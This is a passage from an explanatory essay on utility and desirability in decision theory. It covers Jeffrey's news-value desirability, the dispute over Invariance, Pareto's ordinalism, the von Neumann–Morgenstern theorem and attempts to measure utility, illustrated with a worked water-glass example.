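When the agent is certain of A, P(A) is 1 and P(not-A) is 0. The second term drops out, and Des(A) must be 0. (Strictly, Jeffrey's formula doesn't define desirability for propositions with a probability of 0. The result holds anyway, because if A is certain, the average over the ways in which A could be true is the same as the average over everything that could happen, which is the desirability of the tautology.)

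A desirability of 0 can mean either that the agent is certain of A or that she doesn't care whether A is true. If she doesn't care, then A and not-A have the same desirability, and the equation is satisfied only if both are 0.

To tell these cases apart, we have to look at not-A as well. Let A be the proposition that the taps will run today. If they run, she will have four glasses of water, and if they don't, she will have none. In the water schedule, these holdings have total utilities of 20 and 0, so A is worth 20 more than not-A:

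Des(A) − Des(not-A) = 20

Combining this with the previous equation gives

Des(A) = 20 × (1 − P(A))

Des(not-A) = −20 × P(A)

| P(A) | Des(A) | Des(not-A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | −0.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −18 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | −19.8 | 20 |

At even odds, she would be as pleased to learn that the taps will run as upset to learn that they won't. At 99 per cent, good news would hardly matter to her, but bad news would be almost as bad as news can get. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. Learning that she will survive wouldn't excite her, but learning that she won't would devastate her. In both cases, the desirability of A almost disappears, while the gap between A and not-A, which is Oddie's preference for S over not-S, stays the same.

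The gap stays at exactly 20 only if the evidence about the taps bears on nothing else she cares about. If the evidence also made dirty water more likely, A would become a worse prospect and the gap would shrink.

Before she learns anything, her expected total utility for the day is 20 × P(A), which is 19.8 when P(A) is 99 per cent. The desirability of A is the level she would reach if A were true minus the level she expects, or 20 − 19.8 = 0.2. She would gain the same amount if someone could make A certain. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* connects this result with the economists' habit of measuring desire by what a person would give up to get something. At even odds, she should be willing to give up as much as 10 units of utility to guarantee that the taps run. At 99 per cent, she should give up no more than 0.2, and once she is certain, she should give up nothing.

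The table also shows that desirability differs from felt want. As A becomes less likely, its desirability rises towards 20, so an almost hopeless outcome has a higher desirability than one with even odds. This makes sense for news, since very unlikely good news is very welcome. But people don't always crave things more as their chances get worse, and Oddie's prospective desires end when a person is certain that she won't get what she wants. Jeffrey's theorem describes how a rational agent values news, so using it to explain how strongly people feel their wants requires separate evidence about people.

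In a 2017 book, the philosopher Richard Bradley warns that news value is also only a guide to desirability, because people can learn things from how they receive news that aren't part of the news itself. He gives the extreme example of someone who believes that he is isolated. Whatever news reaches him, he also learns that he isn't isolated. This discovery might delight him, but it doesn't make the reported fact any more desirable. Bradley prefers to explain desirability in terms of what someone would pay to make a proposition true.

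Payment can mislead in another way, because good news isn't always worth bringing about. A high barometer reading is good news for someone planning a picnic, but paying someone to push the needle up would be pointless. Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it would bring about, therefore distinguish desirability from "choiceworthiness". Both weight the same basic values of world states, desirability by how likely each state is if the proposition is true, and choiceworthiness by how likely each would be if the agent made it true.

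### What a thing is worth, given what one has

Marginal utility always depends on what the agent already has, and Jeffrey's theory can express this too. In 1999 Bradley proposed a formula for the desirability of A on the assumption that B is true:

Des(A given B) = Des(A and B) − Des(B)

Learning "A and B" is the same as learning B and then learning A. The desirability of "A and B" should therefore equal the desirability of B plus whatever A adds once B is true. The formula finds what A adds by subtracting the desirability of B from the desirability of "A and B". Schwarz gives a version of Bradley's argument in dollars. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you, so having both is worth $10. If B is already true, you should pay $5 for A, not $10.

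The formula has the same form as marginal utility, U(n) − U(n − 1), so again it doesn't matter where the scale starts. Belief adds one complication, because Des(B) is an average over the ways B could be true, and A may be true in some of them.

Suppose B is that a person drinks a first glass of water and A is that she drinks a second, and that she can't get more than two. One glass has a total utility of 10 and two have 16. If she is sure that no second glass will come unless someone arranges it, B leaves her at 10, and A adds 6, the ordinary marginal utility of the second glass. If there is an even chance that a second glass will come anyway, B is already worth 13, and A adds only 3. If it is certain to come anyway, B is worth 16 and A adds nothing. In general,

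Des(A given B) = (1 − P(A given B)) × the marginal utility of A

This product combines the economists' and philosophers' explanations of a missing want. It is zero if the extra glass would do nothing for her, which is satiation. It is also zero if she is certain to get the glass anyway, however much it would do for her, though in this case, unlike in the first, she has something to lose.

If A and B are the same proposition, Bradley's formula gives Des(A given A) = Des(A) − Des(A) = 0. Once someone has A, having it adds no desirability, which is the death-of-desire principle again.

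### The dispute over Invariance

Some philosophers have assumed the opposite, that the desirability of A stays the same when the agent learns or supposes that A is true:

Des(A given A) = Des(A)

This assumption, called Invariance, became important because David Lewis used it to argue against a theory he called Desire-as-Belief, which says that a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. If G is the proposition that A is good, then Des(A) = P(G). After she learns A, her desire should equal her new degree of belief in G, which is P(G given A). By Invariance, her desire hasn't changed, so P(G given A) must equal P(G). Learning A then can't change how strongly she believes that A is good.

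Lewis showed that ordinary learning breaks this equality. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of one half, so the four combinations (both true, only A, only G, neither) each have a probability of one quarter. She then learns that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out "neither" and leaves the other three combinations with a probability of one third each. The probability of G is now two thirds, but its probability given A is still one half. She can't satisfy Desire-as-Belief both before and after she learns this, unless she revises her beliefs irrationally.

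*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects the argument because Invariance conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis was using. The tautology is always certain, so learning something new should not change how desirable it is. As a proposition A becomes more probable, its desirability moves towards the tautology's and reaches it when A is certain. If A's desirability could never change, as Invariance requires, it must have equalled the tautology's from the start, and so must every other proposition's. This objection holds whether or not the tautology's desirability is set at 0.

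Orri Stefánsson made a similar argument in a 2014 paper, which Schwarz discusses. Once an agent supposes A, she gives it a probability of 1, and it is no longer news. If the tautology still has a desirability of 0 on her updated scale, A must have 0 as well. If we also accept Invariance, A must have had a desirability of 0 even before she supposed it, which is absurd.

Schwarz replies that Invariance also follows from Jeffrey's theory. If we keep the basic values of the world states fixed while the agent learns A, the desirability of A is an average of the same numbers with the same weights as before, so it can't change. Stefánsson's argument needs something else to stay fixed, namely the 0 of the tautology. In general we can't keep both fixed. Schwarz illustrates this with two equally likely world states, w1 and w2, with basic values of +1 and −1. The agent then learns that w2 is the actual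 one. (His post gives the preserved value of w2 as +1, but it should be −1.)

| | Before | After, with basic values fixed | After, with the tautology fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of w1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Value of w2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tautology | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| w1 minus w2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle column, the agent has learned something bad and her whole situation is now worth −1. In the last column, that same situation is worth 0. The two columns differ only in where zero is. Schwarz compares the dispute to an argument over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and says that Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977.

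Each way of measuring desire answers an ordinary question. One is how much someone would pay for A when she already has it, and the answer is nothing, as in Bradley's formula. The other is how happy she would be to find that A is true, and here Schwarz thinks we should keep the old scale. He recommends keeping it in general, because switching scales mid-argument causes mistakes.

Lewis also had a reason for accepting Invariance that didn't depend on news. He thought a fully specific case includes the facts about what is good, so we can value it just by following those facts. If pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer unbearable pain forever, he wrote, that would be good. He was confident that pain is not good, but this made the case very unlikely in his view without changing its value. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* objects that this requires propositions about their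 own goodness, and that someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting any such proposition.

Schwarz's point about scales doesn't by itself settle whether Desire-as-Belief is true. The theory equates desirability with a probability, and probabilities have a fixed 0 and 1, so anyone who holds it has to say which scale for desire she means. Lewis's argument works on one scale and fails on the other. But no one in this dispute thinks that learning A changes which world states the agent prefers. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* makes explicit that the numbers vary with belief because of how we represent desirability, and that the ordering of the world states can stay the same.

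### A zero that moves

The tautology may look like the natural zero that an absolute utility scale would need. Everyone who adopts Jeffrey's convention gives it a desirability of zero, so a positive number means good news and a negative one means bad news. The water example below shows what happens to this zero when a person's beliefs change but her preferences don't.

On Monday, she thinks she is equally likely to get no glasses, one, two or four, so her expected total utility is (0 + 10 + 16 + 20) ÷ 4 = 11.5. On Tuesday, she hears that the supply has improved. She now assigns a probability of 0.1 to no glasses, 0.1 to one, 0.2 to two and 0.6 to four, so her expected total utility is 16.2. The desirability of each outcome on a given day is its total utility minus that day's expected total utility.

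| Glasses | Total utility | Desirability on Monday | Desirability on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −11.5 | −16.2 |
| 1 | 10 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 8.5 | 3.8 |

Two glasses would have been good news on Monday but would be a slight disappointment on Tuesday. She is no less thirsty and ranks the holdings as before, but she now expects more. On Monday, four glasses were nearly twice as desirable as two. On Tuesday that ratio makes no sense, because the desirability of two glasses is negative and that of four is positive. Four glasses are 4 better than two on both days.

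The zero of the tautology is therefore the utility level the agent currently expects, rather than the utility of any particular world state. It moves whenever she learns something that improves or worsens her prospects, and it differs between two people who have the same preferences but different beliefs. It is a natural zero only for changes from what one expects, much as zero days is for waiting times. It can't show whether a whole life or a whole world has zero utility.

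The order of the holdings and the size of the gaps between them are the same on both days. We could explain this, as Schwarz does when he starts from basic values, by saying that she has a fixed number for each world state and subtracts a changing expectation from it. But the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the theory can be set up without complete world states. Whether the gaps have definite sizes at all depends on what her choices can reveal.

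## Can choices show how large a utility is?

A person who takes four glasses of water instead of two shows that she prefers four, but not by how much. Most early marginalists believed that this amount existed and that they could measure it with enough facts. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, credit the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with proving them wrong. However long we watch someone choose between definite amounts of goods, we learn only how she ranks them.

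### Choices between sure things

Pareto argued that if we know a person's utility function, we can work out how they rank bundles of goods, because they prefer whichever of two bundles has the higher number. But we can't work out the function from the ranking, since many functions give the same ranking. Hicks and Allen number five successively better positions as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and then as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. Nothing a person does could be evidence for one series over another.

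For example, squaring the totals in the earlier water schedule leaves the person's choices between definite amounts of water unchanged, but it changes the increments from 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 to 100, 156, 105, 39 and 0. Marginal utility no longer diminishes throughout, since the second increment is now larger than the first, but it is still zero at satiation.

For goods that come in continuous amounts, the chain rule of calculus proves both points. Let U(x) be the total utility of an amount x, and let V(x) = φ(U(x)) be a renumbering, where φ is any smooth function with a positive slope φ′. Then

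V′(x) = φ′(U(x)) × U′(x)

Since φ′ is positive, V′ has the same sign as U′ and is zero exactly where U′ is zero. Satiation therefore comes at the same amount under every numbering. Differentiating again gives

V″(x) = φ″(U(x)) × U′(x)² + φ′(U(x)) × U″(x)

If marginal utility diminishes, U″ is negative, and so is the second term. But the first term is positive when φ curves upwards, and it can outweigh the second. For example, U(x) = 8x − x² reaches satiation at x = 4, and its slopes at amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 4, 2 and 0. The slopes of U² at the same amounts are 84, 96, 60 and 0.

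In both series, marginal utility falls as satiation approaches, because a slope that is positive before satiation and changes smoothly has to fall to reach zero. An ordinalist, who accepts only the order of the numbers, can therefore say that a smoothly fading want weakens near satiation, but not that it weakens throughout.

The first equation also explains why economists lost so little when they gave up measurable utility. A renumbering multiplies the marginal utilities of bread and tea by the same φ′, so their ratio doesn't change. Hicks and Allen call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, which is the quantity of one good that would just compensate someone for losing a small unit of another. The shopper who stopped at four loaves and four packets of tea had marginal utilities of 8 for bread and 16 for tea. For small amounts, she would need about two units of bread to make up for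 one of tea, whichever numbering we use. Gossen's budget rule requires only that this rate match the ratio of the prices, which were 1 shilling for bread and 2 shillings for tea.

Hicks, who wrote the first part of the paper, wanted a new name for the ratio because he didn't trust economists to keep the two marginal utilities together. He wrote that they have "an almost irresistible tendency to wander apart". He also replaced diminishing marginal utility with a law about trade-offs. If a person keeps giving up loaves and getting just enough tea to compensate her, she needs more tea for each loaf than for the one before. This law still holds when utilities are renumbered, but it concerns two goods exchanged for each other, so we can't use it to work out whether a third glass of water adds less utility than the second when everything else stays the same.

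Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, identify an unstated assumption in the ordinalists' reasoning. Many economists argued that because utility merely represents preferences, only its order has meaning. This follows only if preferences are themselves mere rankings. Suppose someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than she prefers tea to herbal tea. A utility function could represent that fact too, if her choices gave us a way to discover it.

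### Bernoulli's logarithm

Gambles looked like a way to measure how large a utility is. Suppose the thirsty person can choose between one glass of water for certain and a coin toss that gives her two glasses on heads and none on tails. If she goes by the average of the original totals, she takes the sure glass, because 10 is more than (16 + 0) ÷ 2 = 8. If she goes by the average of the squared totals, she takes the toss, because (256 + 0) ÷ 2 = 128 is more than 100. So the two numberings predict different choices here, although they predict the same choices whenever the outcomes are certain.

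In 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had proposed averaging utilities in this way to explain why people would pay only a small sum to play a game whose average prize is infinite. He supposed the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. If U′(w) = 1/w, then U(w) = log w, apart from the choice of unit and starting point.

Suppose a woman owns £200 and someone offers her a coin toss in which she would win £200 or lose £100. She would end up with £400 or £100, which is £250 on average, so the bet favours her. But her average utility is

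½ log 400 + ½ log 100 = log √(400 × 100) = log 200

This equals the utility she already has, so she is indifferent. In decision theory, £200 is called her certainty equivalent for the gamble between £400 and £100, which means the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. If she owned £2,000, the same bet would be as good to her as having about £2,044 for certain, so she would accept it.

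The zero of logarithmic utility depends on the unit of money. Because log 1 = 0, utility is zero at one pound if she counts in pounds and at one penny if she counts in pence. Switching from pounds to pence adds log 100 to the utility of every amount of wealth and changes none of her choices.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bernoulli assumed a curve and worked out which gambles people should accept. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reasoned in the other direction, from choices between gambles to a curve. Their axioms, in the form that economists now usually give them, are conditions on an agent's preferences:

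- Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever she would get otherwise.

They proved that for anyone who meets these conditions, there is a utility function over outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

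The third condition, continuity, rules out the infinite totals that were a problem for Jevons. If someone valued keeping her water infinitely more than a cup of coffee, she would not accept even the tiniest risk of dying of thirst to get the coffee. The condition is less strange than it sounds, because people who drive to a café accept a tiny risk of death for a cup of coffee.

The fourth condition, independence, is more demanding. If she prefers tea to coffee, she must also prefer a coin toss between tea and a cake to a coin toss between coffee and the same cake. The cake can't affect the comparison, because she never gets it with either drink. If she did, she might well care which drink goes with it. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* points out that she must also understand the probabilities, take them at face value, and get no pleasure from gambling itself.

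### Building a curve by bisection

When these conditions hold, an experimenter can draw someone's utility curve by bisection, repeatedly finding the amount of money whose utility is halfway between the utilities of two other amounts. The answers below are invented.

He starts by arbitrarily giving £0 a utility of 0 and £1,000 a utility of 1. He then asks which sure amount is as good to her as a coin toss between £0 and £1,000. She says £360, so £360 has a utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. For a toss between £0 and £360 she says £140, which therefore has a utility of 0.25. For a toss between £360 and £1,000 she says £640, which has a utility of 0.75. Raising her utility from 0 to 0.25 therefore takes £140, and each further increase of 0.25 takes another £220, £280 and £360 respectively.

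We can use another toss, between £140 and £640, to check whether her answers are consistent. Its expected utility is (0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so her certainty equivalent should again be £360. If she gives a clearly different answer, no utility curve fits all her choices.

| Amount | Utility | New unit and zero | Utility squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| £140 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.0625 |
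| £360 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| £640 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.5625 |
| £1,000 | 1 | 70 | 1 |

The third column multiplies each utility by 40 and adds 30, and it predicts every choice correctly. The toss between £0 and £1,000 averages 50, which is the number for £360. In the last column, the toss averages 0.5 but £360 has only 0.25, so that column wrongly predicts that she would refuse £360 and insist on nearly £640.

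Nor is there any other way to renumber the curve. Take an amount x, and let p be the chance of £1,000 (with £0 otherwise) that is exactly as good to her as having x for certain. On the original scale, u(x) = p. On any other scale v whose averages predict her choices,

v(x) = p × v(£1,000) + (1 − p) × v(£0) = v(£0) + [v(£1,000) − v(£0)] × u(x)

The new scale is therefore the old one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which means that utility is measured on an interval scale. In both the second and third columns, the increase in utility from £360 to £640 is a quarter of the increase from £0 to £1,000. But £640 has three times the utility of £140 in one column and only one and a half times in the other, so ratios of utility levels have no meaning.

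The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* gives an example of how to use ratios of differences in utility. On a rainy day, someone finds a tasty sandwich as good as a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a whale for a day, and also as good as a 30 per cent chance of sun. She should then find certain sun as good as a 1 in 150 chance of becoming a whale. We could say that a day as a whale is "500 sandwiches better" than her normal day, but this doesn't mean that she would enjoy 500 sandwiches as much. The unit is the difference that one sandwich makes to a normal day, and a second sandwich would add less than the first.

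Baccelli and Mongin point out that the curve is unique only if we predict choices by taking plain averages of its values. We could instead raise e to the power of each utility and compare gambles by the geometric mean of the results. This would predict the same choices, but the new numbers would not be a rescaling of the old ones. So the size of a difference in utility depends partly on a convention about how to combine the numbers.

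### Measuring real people

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure utility curves at Harvard in 1949. According to Moscati, they offered ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen 5-cent bets that they could roll a better hand at poker dice than the one on a card. The experimenters varied the hand and the prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. Subjects sometimes accepted a bet and later refused the same one, so Mosteller and Nogee counted a subject as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it about half the time. They then located seven points on each utility curve and concluded that utility was measurable.

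Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had suggested how to test such measurements. In Moscati's version, someone finds $600 just as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of $1,000 and a 40 per cent chance of $500. She also finds $1,000 just as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of $10,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $500. If $500 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has 1, then $600 has 0.6 and $10,000 has 5. If she maximises expected utility, she must also find $600 just as good as a gamble with a 12 per cent chance of $10,000 and an 88 per cent chance of $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6.

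In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran a more careful experiment at Stanford. They needed an event that subjects would consider exactly as likely to happen as not, but Baccelli and Mongin report that subjects weren't neutral even between heads and tails. The experimenters instead used a die with the nonsense syllable ZEJ or ZOJ on each face. They, too, announced that they had measured utility, but Suppes later conceded that the results were inconclusive.

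Both experiments used small stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin later proved that a utility curve that accounts for noticeable caution about small bets can also imply absurd caution about large ones. Neuroscientists have since used the bisection method with monkeys, offering juice instead of money.

### Does the curve measure worth or caution?

On the invented curve, utility rises as much between £0 and £360 as between £360 and £1,000. If equal rises in utility meant equal amounts of good, the first £360 would do her as much good as the next £640. We could then use choices between gambles to measure the marginal utility that Jevons and Marshall had in mind, and to recover the law that it diminishes.

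There is a good reason to read the curve this way. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, point out that nearly everyone would take a billion dollars for certain over an even chance of two billion. The obvious explanation is that the first billion buys far more important things than the second. If so, people are cautious because extra money matters less the more they have, as Bernoulli thought.

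In the 1950s, the economists Daniel Ellsberg and William Baumol objected that answers about gambles also depend on how a person feels about risk. Suppose Anna and Bert both give the answers £360, £140 and £640. Anna doesn't mind risk in itself, but each extra pound matters less to her than the last. Bert values every pound equally, but he hates not knowing what he will get, so he accepts less than the average prize to avoid the uncertainty. Their answers produce the same curve, but only Anna's shows how much money is worth to her.

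Savage, who did much to develop the theory, also warned readers not to confuse the new utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations" (quoted in Quiggin 2002, *Expected utility*). Baumol argued in a 1958 article, quoted by Econlib, that in the older economists' sense the new index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure". His point is easier to accept if we read it as a claim about sure things, rather than as a denial that the curve is unique up to its unit and zero. Among sure things, the curve gives us only an order, and the sizes of its steps describe choices between gambles.

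Baccelli and Mongin endorse a similar argument from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Algebra shows that if someone prefers a toss between w and z to a toss between x and y, then u(w) − u(x) is greater than u(y) − u(z). It doesn't follow that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. None of the axioms is about strength of preference, so a conclusion about it needs an extra assumption.

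Alaoui and Penta work out what one such assumption would have to be. They imagine a second good, a "yardstick", that a person can trade for money without risk. Each unit of the yardstick is worth the same to her as the last, so the amount she would accept in place of a sum of money m, written f(m), measures what that money is worth to her. They also require that having more of the yardstick never changes which money gambles she prefers. They prove that her utility curve must then have the form u(m) = g(f(m)), where g describes her attitude to "pure risk". The function g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a single parameter, which measures how much she dislikes or enjoys risk.

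This restricts the answers Bert can give. If he values every pound equally and his first answer is £360, g must be exponential, and his other two answers should be about £161 and £621. If he says £140 and £640, either he doesn't value every pound equally or he doesn't meet the conditions. But many other splits between worth and caution fit these answers. Anna's curve could reflect only worth and no caution, in which case the first £360 has half the worth of £1,000. The same curve could also belong to someone who mildly dislikes risk and gets only about 42 per cent of that worth from the first £360.

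To choose between these splits, we would need a yardstick whose own marginal utility stays constant. The marginal utility of most goods falls, and we can't use money to measure its own worth. Alaoui and Penta treat the yardstick as a thought experiment and look for practical substitutes, such as another commodity that comes close enough to the ideal. Their result therefore partly supports both sides. Worth does help to shape the curve, as Bernoulli believed, but we can't infer it from the curve unless we know something about caution from another source.

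### Strength of preference without gambles

We could try to avoid the problem of risk by comparing strengths of preference directly. Pareto had considered whether a consumer can tell which of two changes would please him more, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. The Polish economist Oskar Lange revived the idea in 1934. His proof failed, but the mathematician Franz Alt soon proved that the comparisons yield a utility function on an interval scale if a person can rank changes as consistently as she ranks the options themselves and a few technical conditions hold.

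Lange and his followers expected to get these rankings by asking people to look into their own minds. Introspection can tell them something. The economist David Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, observes that his preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla feels weaker than his preference for a certain praline flavour over both, and much weaker than his preference for not having his house burn down. He surely knows this, but knowing that one gap is exactly twice as large as another requires much more than knowing that it is larger. Gerasimou proposes a theory that uses only the knowledge of which gap is larger. A parent can say that she prefers school A to school B more than she prefers school C to school D, without assuming that anyone can put numbers on the gaps.

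Suppes wanted to measure utility from people's choices instead of their reports. In a 1955 paper with Muriel Winet, he imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer and can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she makes the first trade, it seems that she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster more than she prefers the blender to the waxer. Suppose the waffle iron has a utility of 9, the toaster 5, the blender 7 and the waxer 4. The first trade would add 4 and the second would add 3, so she makes the first.

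Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend this method as the only one of Suppes's proposals in which choices can bear on strength of preference. But the housewife is also making an ordinary choice between two pairs of goods. The first trade leaves her with a waffle iron and a waxer, worth a total of 13, and the second with a toaster and a blender, worth 12. This method needs no assumptions about risk, but we can infer the sizes of the gaps only if the utilities of the two goods in each pair simply add up. If she likes to make toast and a milkshake together, the toaster and blender might be worth 15 to her as a pair. She would then make the second trade, even though her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster, taken separately, is still the stronger one.

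Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much she would pay for each trade. This works only if money matters equally to her whichever appliances she owns. In 1965 Luce and Suppes wrote that they knew of no experiment that had used either method.

How often someone chooses each of two options is also an unreliable measure of the gap in utility between them. The measure assumes that people waver when the gap is small and choose consistently when it is large. In Savage's counterexample, a boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But when offered the two bicycles, he takes the fancy one without hesitation. If wavering measured the gaps, two small gaps would add up to a large one. More likely, he finds it hard to compare a pony with a bicycle and easy to compare two bicycles.

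People can also fail to notice small improvements. In *Utility and the theory of welfare*, Armstrong (1951) points out that someone may be indifferent between each option in a series and the next, but clearly prefer the last to the first. He concludes that indifference doesn't prove that two options are equally good for a person. Counting the barely noticeable steps between two options would measure the difference in utility only if every step were the same size. Fechner made that assumption about sensations, but choices can't confirm it for utility.

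### Why choices never fix a zero

Choices can therefore determine differences in utility only if we make a strong assumption, such as that a person's caution about gambles comes entirely from how much they value the prizes, or that the utilities of separate goods add up. If both methods gave the same ratios between these differences for the same person, that would be some evidence that they measure the same thing. But even perfect agreement would not give us a natural zero.

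If we add 30 to the utility of every outcome, the expected utility of every gamble also rises by 30, because the probabilities add up to 1. She therefore still prefers the same gambles. The gap in utility between any two outcomes also stays the same, so she makes the same swaps. Any choice she makes fits the new numbers as well as the old ones.

Choices can't show that an outcome has zero utility, even one that might seem to have none in itself, such as an hour of dreamless sleep. Suppose a person is indifferent between an hour of dreamless sleep and an hour of dull work. The two then have the same utility for her, and we can call that level zero if we like. But to say that it really is zero, we would have to assume that dreamless sleep is worth nothing to her, and she could make the same choices if it were worth a great deal.

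## Is utility a quantity in the mind or a summary of preferences?

There are two ways to understand the number a utility function gives to an outcome. On the realist reading, it measures something in the agent's mind that helps cause her preferences. Jill takes the banana because she wants it more than the apple, and the two utilities measure how much she wants each. On the constructive reading, the number only summarises her preferences, like the numbers on Jill's sheet of lined paper.

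If utility only summarises preferences, and preferences don't fix a zero, then utility has no natural zero. If utility is a quantity in the mind, it might have a natural zero that choices don't reveal. Temperature turned out to have one, at about −273 degrees Celsius, although you couldn't tell this from the Celsius scale alone.

### Pleasure and strength of desire

The oldest realist view is that utility is pleasure minus pain. Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism, thought these two feelings govern everything people do. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument, the "hedonimeter", that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Its unit would be the smallest increase in pleasure the person could notice, and Edgeworth took all such increases to be equal. On this view utility has a natural zero, because an hour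 with neither pleasure nor pain has zero utility, whatever the person would trade for it.

But people seem to want things besides pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, describes a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A hedonist has to reply that both women mistakenly expect to be better off. That may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology that a definition of utility shouldn't settle in advance.

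The notes therefore define utility as the extent to which an agent wants an outcome, whatever her reasons. Bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror and love all count, whether or not she is conscious of them. Being hungry can have more utility for her than being dead, although she wants neither. Utility in this sense does not measure what is good for her, since someone in an abusive relationship may want most of all to please her partner.

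The notes argue that such different motives should add up to one number because a person facing a decision has to make a single choice. She can't take one option on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so she must somehow weigh her motives against each other. But she could also choose by following a rule such as "keep your promises, and otherwise do what is most pleasant", without adding up the strengths of her motives. The notes leave the mechanism open: if psychologists found 23 factors that inhibit and reinforce one another, the notes would still model the whole network with one utility function. That function would describe what the network does, but it might not correspond to any single thing inside it. For a realist, some quantity in the mind must do the weighing.

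### Reading utility off choices

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that used no psychological quantities. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she "reveals" that she prefers the first. The theory requires only that her purchases don't contradict each other.

The shopper with 12 shillings who bought four loaves and four packets of tea could have afforded six loaves and three packets, so she revealed a preference for the four-and-four bundle. Suppose bread then rises to 2 shillings and tea falls to 1, and she has 15 shillings. Six loaves and three packets now cost 15, and four of each cost 12. If she buys the six-and-three bundle, she reveals the opposite preference and breaks Samuelson's condition. If her purchases never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, economists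 can construct a utility function that fits them.

Samuelson built preferences out of choices, but the constructive reading of utility doesn't require this. Jill might have a real ranking of fruit in her mind without any quantities behind it. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) describes the standard view in decision theory as constructive in this weaker sense. On that view, having certain utilities is just having preferences that fit them. If a woman's preferences don't match the expected utilities we have calculated for her, we have used the wrong utilities, and she hasn't made a mistake.

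In the blog post *There is no utility function*, the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that people always have preferences a utility function could summarise. He argues that preferences can be incoherent, in which case no function fits them, and that they often don't exist until someone asks about them. Robert Goldfarb replied in the comments that a utility function is a modelling device, like a perfect vacuum in physics, and that we should ask only whether it helps us build useful theories. This is a good answer on the constructive reading, because a rough summary can still be useful, but it doesn't help a realist, because a model can be useful without describing anything in the mind.

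### Why a representation theorem can't decide

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem. It proves that a utility function fits any preferences that meet certain conditions, but not that people with such preferences have the function in their heads. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, illustrate this with a cash machine, which we can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

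Their other example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility, and then his beliefs and desires are replaced by Moriarty's while his preferences somehow stay the same. His utility function under the theorem also stays the same, because it depends only on his preferences, so it no longer describes his desires.

For a given rule of choice, only one utility function fits a person's preferences, apart from the choice of unit and zero. A realist might appeal to this uniqueness, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that it depends on the rule. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, extends the point to beliefs, arguing that a different measure of belief can fit the same preferences under a different rule.

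In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) used this fact to question what we can learn about beliefs from choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Savage later proved a theorem that recovers both a person's degrees of belief and her utilities from her preferences. Suppose a woman going out for the day can either rely on the public taps, which will give her four glasses of water if they are running and none if they aren't, or carry a bottle that holds one glass. In the water schedule, four glasses have a utility of 20, one has 10 and none has 0. She believes to degree 0.6 that the taps will run. Relying on the taps has an expected utility of 0.6 × 20 = 12 and carrying the bottle has 10, so she relies on the taps.

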